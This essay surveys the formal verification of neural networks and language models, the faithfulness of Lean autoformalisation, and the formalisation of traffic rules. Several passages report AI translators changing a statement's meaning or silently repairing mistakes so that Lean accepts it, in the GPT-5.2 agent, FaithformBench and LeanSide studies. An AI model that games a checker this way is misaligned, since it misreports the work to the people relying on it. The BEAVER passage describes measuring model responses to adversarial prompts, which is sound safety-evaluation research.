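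Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks it was tried on, in just under eight hours altogether. The general-purpose SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of eight simpler problems within the limit of four hours per problem, while Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds.

When Reluplex found a counterexample, people still had to decide whether the network or the specification was wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, much slower intruder. It failed on 35 networks. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the team later accepted this behaviour, so the requirement had been wrong. In another case, Reluplex found an input where a network should have advised "clear of conflict" or a continued weak left turn, but did neither. That network disagreed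 with the original table, and the plan was to retrain it.

The ten properties do not cover whether aircraft following the advice will collide. Proving that they will not would require a model of how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. Their solver also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they could not fully guarantee its results.

### Bounds and branches

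The best current verifiers combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show both. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

**Interval bounds.** The simplest kind of bound propagation carries a lowest and highest possible value through the network. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same bounds, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. y cannot actually reach 2, because h₁ is 1 only when x₂ = 0 and h₂ is 1 only when x₂ = 1. The intervals miss this because they do not record that both units depend on the same x₂.

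**Linear bounds.** A better method bounds each neuron by a linear formula in the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. Adding these cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 1/2, which is at most 1.5. This bound proves the claim, but it could not prove that y is at most 1.2.

**Branch-and-bound** tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases according to whether a unit is active. If h₁ is inactive, then y = h₂, which is at most 1, and this branch is finished. If h₁ is active, the linear bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits again, on h₂. If h₂ is inactive, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If both units are active, y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 1. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives exactly 1, so 1 is the true maximum.

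The verifier needed three cases here instead of four because one branch closed before it had to split on h₂. In a network with hundreds of units, closing a branch early can eliminate an enormous number of cases. But there is no guarantee that many branches will close early. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst case can be very slow.

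*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition where researchers compare their verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its straight lines to make the bounds as tight as it can, and runs the calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) for speed. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, some of which took days to check in 2017. Each tool now gets 116 seconds per question.

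### Robustness as a stand-in for meaning

The ACAS Xu specifications can refer to distance and speed because the aircraft's sensors supply these quantities to the network as inputs. A camera network instead receives the brightness of thousands of pixels. Nobody knows how to write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when they show a pedestrian, and such a formula would leave little need for the network.

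Verifiers therefore prove a substitute property called local robustness. They start from an image x that a person has labelled, and prove that the network gives the same label to every image x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε. The proof's meaning depends on the person's label and on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. This assumption is safe when ε is 1/255, which is one level on the usual brightness scale. But if a pedestrian in the picture moves one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than ε, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't make the label right, because a network can give all of these images the same wrong label, such as "lamp post" for a pedestrian.

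The original norm also does not determine how large ε should be. Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one point, the network's advice was stable for changes of up to 0.025 in each input, but not for changes of up to 0.05. They expected that people would have to set acceptable thresholds separately for each point.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) noted that most research nevertheless went into this kind of property. It is hard to achieve even for small images. One set of benchmarks in the 2026 competition uses networks trained specifically for provable robustness. At ε = 2/255, the best network labelled 66% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, correctly and with a proof of robustness, compared with 84% correctly when no proof was required. At ε = 8/255, the best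 result with proof was about 35%, and even without proof those networks labelled only 57% of the images correctly.

Some benchmarks describe changes in more meaningful terms than pixels. One tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Another uses a generator network, which takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance requested. The generator formally defines "a vehicle ten metres ahead" as whatever it draws when its distance input is ten metres. Whether its pictures resemble real roads has to be tested separately.

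### Sentences and the embedding gap

Recent laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. To comply, a chatbot must recognise when someone is asking whether it is human, and people ask this in countless ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am i texting to a real human?" *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) examines what it takes to prove that a network recognises all such questions.

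Neural networks operate on numbers, so a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A small network then uses the embedding to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. Each embedding is a point in a high-dimensional space, and a verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in some region of that space.

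Every point in an image space is a picture, even if it looks odd, but most points in an embedding space are not the embedding of any sentence. A verified region may therefore contain infinitely many points but hardly any sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, and also use the term when sentences with different meanings have embeddings that are close together.

Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the proof succeeds. Generalisability is how well the verified regions capture new sentences with the same meaning, estimated using software-generated rewordings. If the regions are balls of a fixed size around known sentences, improving one measure worsens the other, because larger balls contain more rewordings but are harder to verify.

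Casadio and colleagues instead built the regions from language. They generated variants of a sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, then drew a box around the embeddings of all of them and rotated it to fit more tightly. The tightest possible shape, the convex hull, takes too much computation in so many dimensions. The boxes did better than the balls on both measures. Comparing volumes showed that this was partly because the boxes had a better size and partly because their shape followed the meaning more closely. Training the classifier on points from these regions also made it easier to verify, more so than training on points from balls or adding more sentences.

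A verified box can still contain sentences with the wrong meaning. One of the originals was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" The language model Vicuna reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not a question about being a robot. If its embedding lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the chatbot will always mistake it for one. The proof covers only the region, so evidence is still needed that the sentences inside it have the intended meaning. Casadio and colleagues therefore report how often such errors occur, alongside the other two measures, and use human evaluation, among other checks, to improve the rewordings.

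The same line of work produced safeNLP, a competition benchmark with one network for questions about being a robot and another for medical queries. Each network has only about 4,000 weights and takes embeddings of 30 numbers as input. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the embeddings or the chatbot's reply.

Casadio's group aims to prove that a classifier recognises a meaning, but the same kind of proof could support other norms. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal fairness certificates for language models, because replacing a word with a synonym can change a model's prediction.

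### How large a network can be

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the size of the input region matters as well. The 2026 competition included these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs the proof must cover | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | A box of sentence embeddings | The class is correct |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | The advice or its score meets a condition |
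| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | The label stays correct |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | Small ranges of five numbers | The estimated distance is close to the requested one |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | The label stays correct |

The transformers use the same architecture as language models but are tiny, with two or three layers. They label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

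Of the main track's 3,373 questions, α,β-CROWN settled 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples, leaving about 6% undecided. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 questions settled. These scores measure the tools' performance on problems that researchers picked for a competition with time limits, and they don't carry over to networks in general.

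The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a tool reports that a property holds, the competition does not require a proof that another program could check, the way Rocq's kernel checked Claude's proofs about open-source libraries. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually. For now, one of their benchmarks contains hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report that a false property holds. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks with rounding, so a verifier's result may not hold for the network as it runs when a score is very close to a limit.

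Memory is a practical limit on verification. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard bound propagation has to keep the network's weight matrices and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single GPU. They adapt methods for training large models on several GPUs.

### Proofs about language models

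Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights, is about 500 times the size of VGGNet16. It also produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. Researchers have so far obtained guarantees about language models by asking much narrower questions.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) examines one small skill, closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Somani started with a variant of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. He removed its normalisation steps, which involve square roots and division, replaced some of its attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) with short symbolic programs, and retrained only the weights that read and write those programs' results. This left a circuit with three connections. For a fixed list of 1,280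 prompts, a solver proved that the circuit always gives the right mark the higher score, that irrelevant changes to the prompt make no difference, and that each connection matters for at least one prompt.

A computer could establish the first of these results by running all 1,280 prompts. A fourth result covers infinitely many cases. It shows that the choice stays the same when the internal numbers used in the last step each change by up to 0.01. The last step is linear, so the calculation is exact. If the right mark leads the wrong one by a margin m, and the weights for the two marks differ by uᵢ on the i-th internal number, then changes of at most ε can reduce the lead by at most ε × Σ|uᵢ|. The choice therefore stays the same whenever m is larger than ε × Σ|uᵢ|.

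The guarantee is a proof, but it applies to a model that Somani rebuilt for the purpose. After several failed attempts to find a verifiable circuit in the trained network, Somani concluded that "we must build the object we can verify". The proof also compares only the two quotation marks, so some other word could still be the model's top prediction. Outside the 1,280 prompts, the solver found a case where the circuit gives the wrong answer. For a nearly identical task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

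*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with the existing models BERT-tiny (4.4 million weights) and GPT-2. It uses bound propagation to track the possible internal values for each token when the input varies slightly. In a test on BERT-tiny with groups of five paraphrases, regions shaped to fit the paraphrases revealed a difference between two attention heads that ball-shaped regions did not. Casadio and colleagues had a similar result with sentence classifiers. The method handles linear steps exactly but approximates others, such as normalisation, so its bounds can be wider than the true range of values.

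Much larger models can be verified if each guarantee covers only one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier of the same name that bounds the probability that a model's response to a prompt passes a given test. The verifier builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and tests each completed response. If responses with a total probability of 0.60 have passed and responses with a total of 0.15 have failed, the other 0.25 is unresolved, so the probability of passing must lie between 0.60 and 0.85. These bounds are certain, with no sampling error, and hold whenever the user stops the search.

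Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They called a prompt risky if the model's response had a probability below 0.9 of passing. Of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, BEAVER proved 279 risky and one safe for Llama 3.3, and left 20 undecided. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, it proved 93 risky and 74 safe, and left 133 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. With the same computing budget, a verifier that sampled complete responses proved far fewer prompts risky. But the responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens, a sentence or two, and the number of possible responses grows very quickly with length.

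Text counted as toxic if Detoxify, an existing classifier, scored it at least 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantee is relative to the chosen test. If Detoxify misses a veiled insult, BEAVER counts it as a pass, and the bounds are still correct for that test. The test for leaked private data needs less interpretation because it checks for any of 3,294 email addresses from a public archive of the energy company Enron.

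Wadhwa and colleagues had to use statistics to go beyond individual prompts. They drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set of requests combined with hostile instructions. They concluded from the privacy results, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the whole set is risky for every one of the five models. This figure applies to that set of attacks, not to ordinary use.

BEAVER also examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each sampled piece of reasoning, it bounded the probability that the answer following it would pass. In a test on writing secure code, the code drafted in the reasoning often had none of the flaws being tested for. Yet in 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for another, BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of containing such a flaw.

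## When a Lean proof does not match the written proof

Mathematics should be the easiest kind of ordinary language to translate into formulas. Words like "continuous" have standard definitions, while "toxic" has no agreed one, and mathematical symbols don't need sensors to link them to the world. If translation still loses or adds meaning in mathematics, vague words cannot be the only cause.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The mathematician Tom Hales took up formal proof to convince others of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Peter Scholze used it because he wanted to convince himself of one of his own results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that arises because no researcher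 can personally check every result.

A Lean file contains the formal statement of a theorem and its proof. Lean's kernel, like Rocq's, checks the proof, and de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that other people can export the proof and check it independently. But the kernel does not check the English text, so it cannot show that the formal statement means the same as the written theorem, or that the formal proof follows the written one.

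### One theorem, two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. Whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth has been a Millennium Prize Problem since 2000. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions can blow up, meaning some quantity grows without limit in finite time. It published a prose paper and a Lean repository that it described as formalising the paper's results.

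In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare the Lean proof with the written proof. They conclude that the Lean proof uses a different argument in several places, so checking it gives no guarantee that the written proof is correct. They do not dispute the Lean theorem or claim that the written proof is wrong.

Their main example is an estimate on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. Take a smooth function F on the torus whose average is zero, and let N be the operation of differentiating in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). Then N⁻¹F is the function with average zero that gives F when differentiated in that direction. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions of the estimate are:

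Prose: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The written version requires bounds on four more derivatives of F than it gives for N⁻¹F, and the Lean version requires five more.

We can see where the numbers come from by writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). A larger |k| means a higher frequency.

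1. If the derivatives of F up to order r are bounded, the strength of wave k is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻ʳ.
2. Undoing N means dividing wave k by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be small, but never smaller than a constant divided by 1 + |k|, so the division costs at most one power of 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives costs m more powers.

With r = m + 4, wave k therefore contributes at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with |k| close to R is roughly proportional to R, so the sum over all waves behaves like the sum of R × R⁻³ = 1/R², which is finite. The Lean proof reuses a general lemma that uses four derivatives to make the sum finite, with exponent −4 instead of −3. Steps 2 and 3 already use m + 1 derivatives, so the Lean proof uses m + 5 in total.

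The prose estimate is therefore stronger, and the short argument for it looks sound, but Lean has not checked it. The blow-up theorem is unaffected, because F has derivatives of every order and the weaker estimate was enough for the rest of the Lean proof. But a mathematician who reused the prose estimate elsewhere because "it was checked in Lean" would be mistaken.

The two proofs also differ in how they bound the effect of the pressure, a step in showing that two solutions must be the same. The written proof uses a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier case of that theorem, which weakens its bound by adding a term that measures how steeply the velocity varies. But the Lean bound holds at every moment, whereas the written proof gives its bound only for almost every moment. Bastounis and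 colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

The mismatch arises because an AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean draft until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem counts as success, whether or not it resembles the original, so an error in the written proof can lead the system to find a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with school algebra. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write up a false proof of it in Lean. The false proof relies on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A student who saw only that the file compiled would conclude that the original argument was right.

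How much a mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The Lean proof is enough to establish whether solutions blow up, if its final statement is faithful, but it is not enough for someone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on its lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues stress that mathematicians value a proof largely for its methods, which may apply to other problems. Norms also come with reasons, and a machine-checked proof that reached the same conclusion differently would not show that the reasons people gave were good.

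Finding a mismatch is much easier than the length of these proofs suggests. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether the Lean code matched the lemma with the torus estimate, it identified the extra derivative and the lines of code responsible in 3 minutes and 24 seconds, but they had told it which lemma to examine.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem. Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook. Its author lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on with whole-number coefficients, picks one of them, pₑ, and defines two numbers:

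- nₑ is the smallest natural number n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.
- rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1).

The author then remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but nₑ, the smallest n for which the equation has no solution, may not exist. If the equation has a solution for every n, the remark does not refer to any actual number.

Deciding whether nₑ exists is extremely hard. In 1900 David Hilbert asked, as the tenth problem on his list, for a method of deciding whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can do this, because for any computer program there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. For that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one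 input.

Suppose a device could answer every halting question correctly. Someone could ask it whether the program halts on input 0, then on 1, then on 2, and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, this search will eventually find that input, but if the program halts on every input, the search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no way of using the device solves the problem for every polynomial. More complex definitions, which alternate "for every" and "there exists", raise the difficulty one level at a time without limit.

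Lean's conventions can hide the fact that a number does not exist. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has a function called sInf that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. A translation that uses sInf still sets nₑ to 0 and rₑ to 1, and Lean accepts the identity, which becomes 4 = 4.

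But a translator can leave open whether nₑ exists by making its existence an explicit assumption: if some n leaves the equation without a solution, and nₑ is the smallest such n, then the identity holds. Lean will accept this statement for any polynomial, but anyone who wants to use the result for a particular polynomial must first prove that nₑ exists.

One could object that the textbook's author took the existence of nₑ for granted rather than merely supposing it. Bertrand Russell's 1905 theory of descriptions keeps this commitment by translating the claim as "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for it". This sentence is false if no such n exists, but it is still a translation, and producing it also requires no knowledge of whether nₑ exists.

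The problem is hard because Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator to always give an answer and to declare the remark untranslatable whenever nₑ does not exist. Such a translator must determine whether the author's mathematics is correct, as well as express it. If faithfulness means keeping the meaning of a text even when the text is wrong, translation alone does not require this check.

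The theorem is a worst-case result, like Rice's, and it applies equally to a human translator who follows a fixed method. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "unknown". Real textbooks usually prove that an object exists before naming it, and the translator can then translate that proof too.

The theorem also does not explain the errors that Bastounis and colleagues found in practice. Telling m + 4 from m + 5 does not require solving an undecidable problem. Their simplest illustration does not involve computability either. If a system is asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" instead of "odd", Lean accepts the result because there are also infinitely many primes.

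### Statements that compile but mean something else

A Lean proof that differs from the written proof still establishes the theorem if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. An error in the statement is more serious, because the Lean proof then establishes a different claim from the written one.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. They give three versions in Lean, which amount to the following:

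- Version A: if K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- Version B: the same, without the condition that K is not empty.
- Version C: under the assumptions of version A, for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three versions compile. Version B is false, because the empty set is compact but contains no x. Version C is trivially true, because x can always be y itself. A developer who required a proof as well as successful compilation would reject version B but accept version C.

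Mohammad and Sheikh call version A faithful, although version B is closest to the English sentence, which never mentions empty sets. They count a formal statement as faithful if competent mathematicians would accept it as expressing the sentence, and mathematicians supply the missing condition from habit. So even in mathematics a good translation may have to add a premise, as it did with the ambulance in the park, and the practice of a community of readers determines which premises to add.

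Errors of this kind can spread through a large project. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in spring 2026 Meta announced it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined the formalised statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Another member, Brian Nugent, found that the results proved for a book on algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models.

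In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how many formal translations compile and how many are faithful. They asked AI systems to formalise 400 statements from graduate-level textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra, without proving them. The textbooks had no correct formal versions, so a computer could not try to prove the translations equivalent to them, as Verus does with program specifications. Instead, two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each translation from 0 to 10. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and both scores were at least 9.

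The best-equipped system was an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could request a draft from a specialised translator, search Mathlib and the web, and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 89.5% of the statements but were judged faithful for only 60.5%. In a revised version of the study, with 227 statements, the figures were 87.2% and 57.7%. Human reviewers then checked all 67 translations that had compiled but been rejected, and confirmed 54 as real errors, so most of the gap between the two figures reflects unfaithful translations, at least for this agent.

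Lean's error messages helped the agent, but they also produced much of the gap between statements that compiled and statements that counted as faithful. Without any tools, 54 of GPT-5.2's 227 statements compiled, and 45 of those counted as faithful. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 of those counted as faithful, so the number that compiled but did not count as faithful rose from 9 to 76. The agent can fix a compile error by changing the statement's meaning. When it had access to error messages, 83% of its translations counted as faithful if it finished in one or two steps, but only 12% if it needed 19 or more.

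One of the errors again involves a default value. The textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, leaving the reader to assume that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib gives every square matrix an "inverse", which is the zero matrix if no real inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix satisfies all the formal assumptions but does not contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The reviewer who gave it 10 may have assumed real inverses, as the textbook's author did, since each symbol looks right.

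Without tools, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of the revised study's statements accepted, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Two other AI runs reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected. They attributed only 4 rejections to translation errors, most of the rest to the judge's mistakes, and the others to defects in the textbook statements. The review had earlier missed about one in six of the errors people had found, nobody checked the accepted translations, and both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, translating a correct textbook statement is clearly much less of a problem than it was with GPT-5.2.

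As translators improve, a judge's rejections mean less. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful translations that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%. Zhang and colleagues found nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 graded differently, and used Lean to prove that the two statements in each pair were equivalent.

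A judge can also take part in the translation. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports on CriticLean, in which one model rejects translations it classifies as unfaithful and another tries again. This raised accuracy from 38% to 84% on a set of olympiad problems. The result still depends on the critic's reading of the text, the step at which Meta's checks failed.

### Mistakes that disappear in translation

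Textbook statements are nearly always true, so a system that translates everything into a true formal statement can score well on them. People who want to check reasoning need a translator that preserves mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems do this, without needing a correct formal version of each text.

They took 12,784 steps from solutions to mathematical problems that experts had marked as free of errors. A language model then altered each step slightly to make it false. The translation systems worked on both versions, and a separate program tried to prove or refute each formal statement. Cornish and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a translation can compile and still be unfaithful:

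- Error induction: a correct step becomes a false formal statement.
- Silent correction: an incorrect step becomes a true formal statement.
- Semantic drift: the truth value survives, but the meaning changes.

The test detects error induction and silent correction when the prover succeeds, but it misses semantic drift. A system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every incorrect one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. A weak prover also misses failures, so the method gives only a lower bound on how often a system is unfaithful. The method assumes that the altered steps are false, and three language models judged that 97.8% of them were.

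In one example, a real number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and the solution correctly concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The altered step changes 45 to 51. When Kimina, a model trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean, translated the altered step, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the assumption is impossible and the proof that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 is vacuous. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly made x a real number.

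Other systems failed to preserve the mistake in different ways. One altered step gave the length of a line segment as 12 instead of 13, and GPT-5.2 translated it as 12 = 12. Another step calculated the change from a purchase by adding the cost to the amount paid. Claude Opus 4.7 made this wrong equation an assumption, which made the equation trivial to prove. Qwen Plus translated a wrong factorisation inside a fraction using natural numbers, for which Lean rounds division down, so both sides became 0 and the false equation became true.

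Cornish and colleagues tested four specialised translators and four general-purpose models. All the specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also silently corrected errors most often on the three harder sets of problems. This is a plausible result of training a model to produce statements that Lean can prove. The general-purpose models corrected errors less often, but their prompt included an explicit instruction to formalise mistakes exactly as written, which may explain part of the difference.

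Real mistakes by students produced the same pattern. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary language, translates each step into Lean and reports whether Lean can verify it. In 23 sessions with students from a linear algebra course, experts judged that the system had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully. The rate was more than ten times as high for incorrect steps, which the tool is meant to catch.

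Twelve of the unfaithful translations came from the system's attempts to make a step compile. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions do not match. In Lean, this product is an ill-formed expression rather than a false claim, so it doesn't compile. The system kept revising the expression until it compiled, which repaired the student's mistake even though the system had been instructed to preserve the meaning. No faithful translation exists here in the chosen vocabulary, and the system should have stopped and reported the mismatch. Lean can detect mismatched dimensions immediately, unlike the missing number nₑ.

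The students were a useful check. The system translated each formal step back into English so that they could say whether it was what they had meant. None of them knew enough Lean to write a proof in it, but they agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. The 83% figure is rough because only 40 steps were unfaithful. The students also had the advantage of judging translations of their own words, which people checking someone else's proof or rule do not have.

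## Writing the traffic rule on safe distance as a formula

A speed limit looks like the easiest traffic rule for a computer to enforce. The limit and the car's speed are both numbers, and speeding is generally a strict liability offence, so the driver's reasons don't matter. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment that tested whether programmers would agree on how to apply such a rule. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, they asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement using speeds that a sensor had recorded in a car during an hour-long commute.

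The programmers worked separately, in three groups. One group had to apply the letter of the law, another had to apply its intent, and the third received a detailed specification that had passed a legal review. For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

The results could differ so much partly because the law had never settled how to count offences. A police officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, but a sensor takes a continuous series. At one reading per second, two minutes of speeding could be one offence or 120. According to the article *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers had to choose between these counts and decide whether a longer violation was a worse one.

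A speed limit at least comes with a number. The rule that a driver must keep a safe distance does not.

### From a treaty to a checker

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, requires a driver to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it brakes suddenly. The German Road Traffic Regulation has a similar rule, which *SanDRA* (2025) translates as requiring a distance "generally" large enough to stop safely.

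In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff wanted to formalise traffic rules to settle who is liable after a crash. They argued that a vehicle proved to always obey these rules cannot be responsible for a collision. That conclusion holds only if a court accepts the formal rules as a correct reading of the law.

A year later, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, pointed out that the treaty describes what a safe distance achieves but gives no figure to compare a distance with. They derived one from a simple model. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b moves vt − ½bt² metres in t seconds, and stops after v²/(2b) metres. A distance is safe if the two cars, both braking as hard as they can, are never in the same place at the same time. There are three cases:

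- If the rear car stops before it reaches the point where the front car began to brake, there is no collision.
- If the rear car would need to stop level with the front car's final position or beyond it, there is a collision.
- If the rear car would stop between those two points, there is usually no collision, but the cars can still touch while both are moving.

In the last case, comparing the cars' final positions can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. Suppose a car at 30 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², is 32 metres behind a car at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s². The rear car needs 56.25 metres to stop, and the front car would stop 32 + 25 = 57 metres from where the rear car started, so their calculated final positions are 75 centimetres apart. But the gap after t seconds is 32 − 20t + 3t² metres, which reaches zero after 2⅔ seconds. To avoid the collision, the rear driver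 needed an initial gap of more than 33⅓ metres.

Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle that their checker accepts a distance exactly when the model contains no collision. They then ran it on 3.9 million data points from a highway in California, and it classified 99.74% of them as safe.

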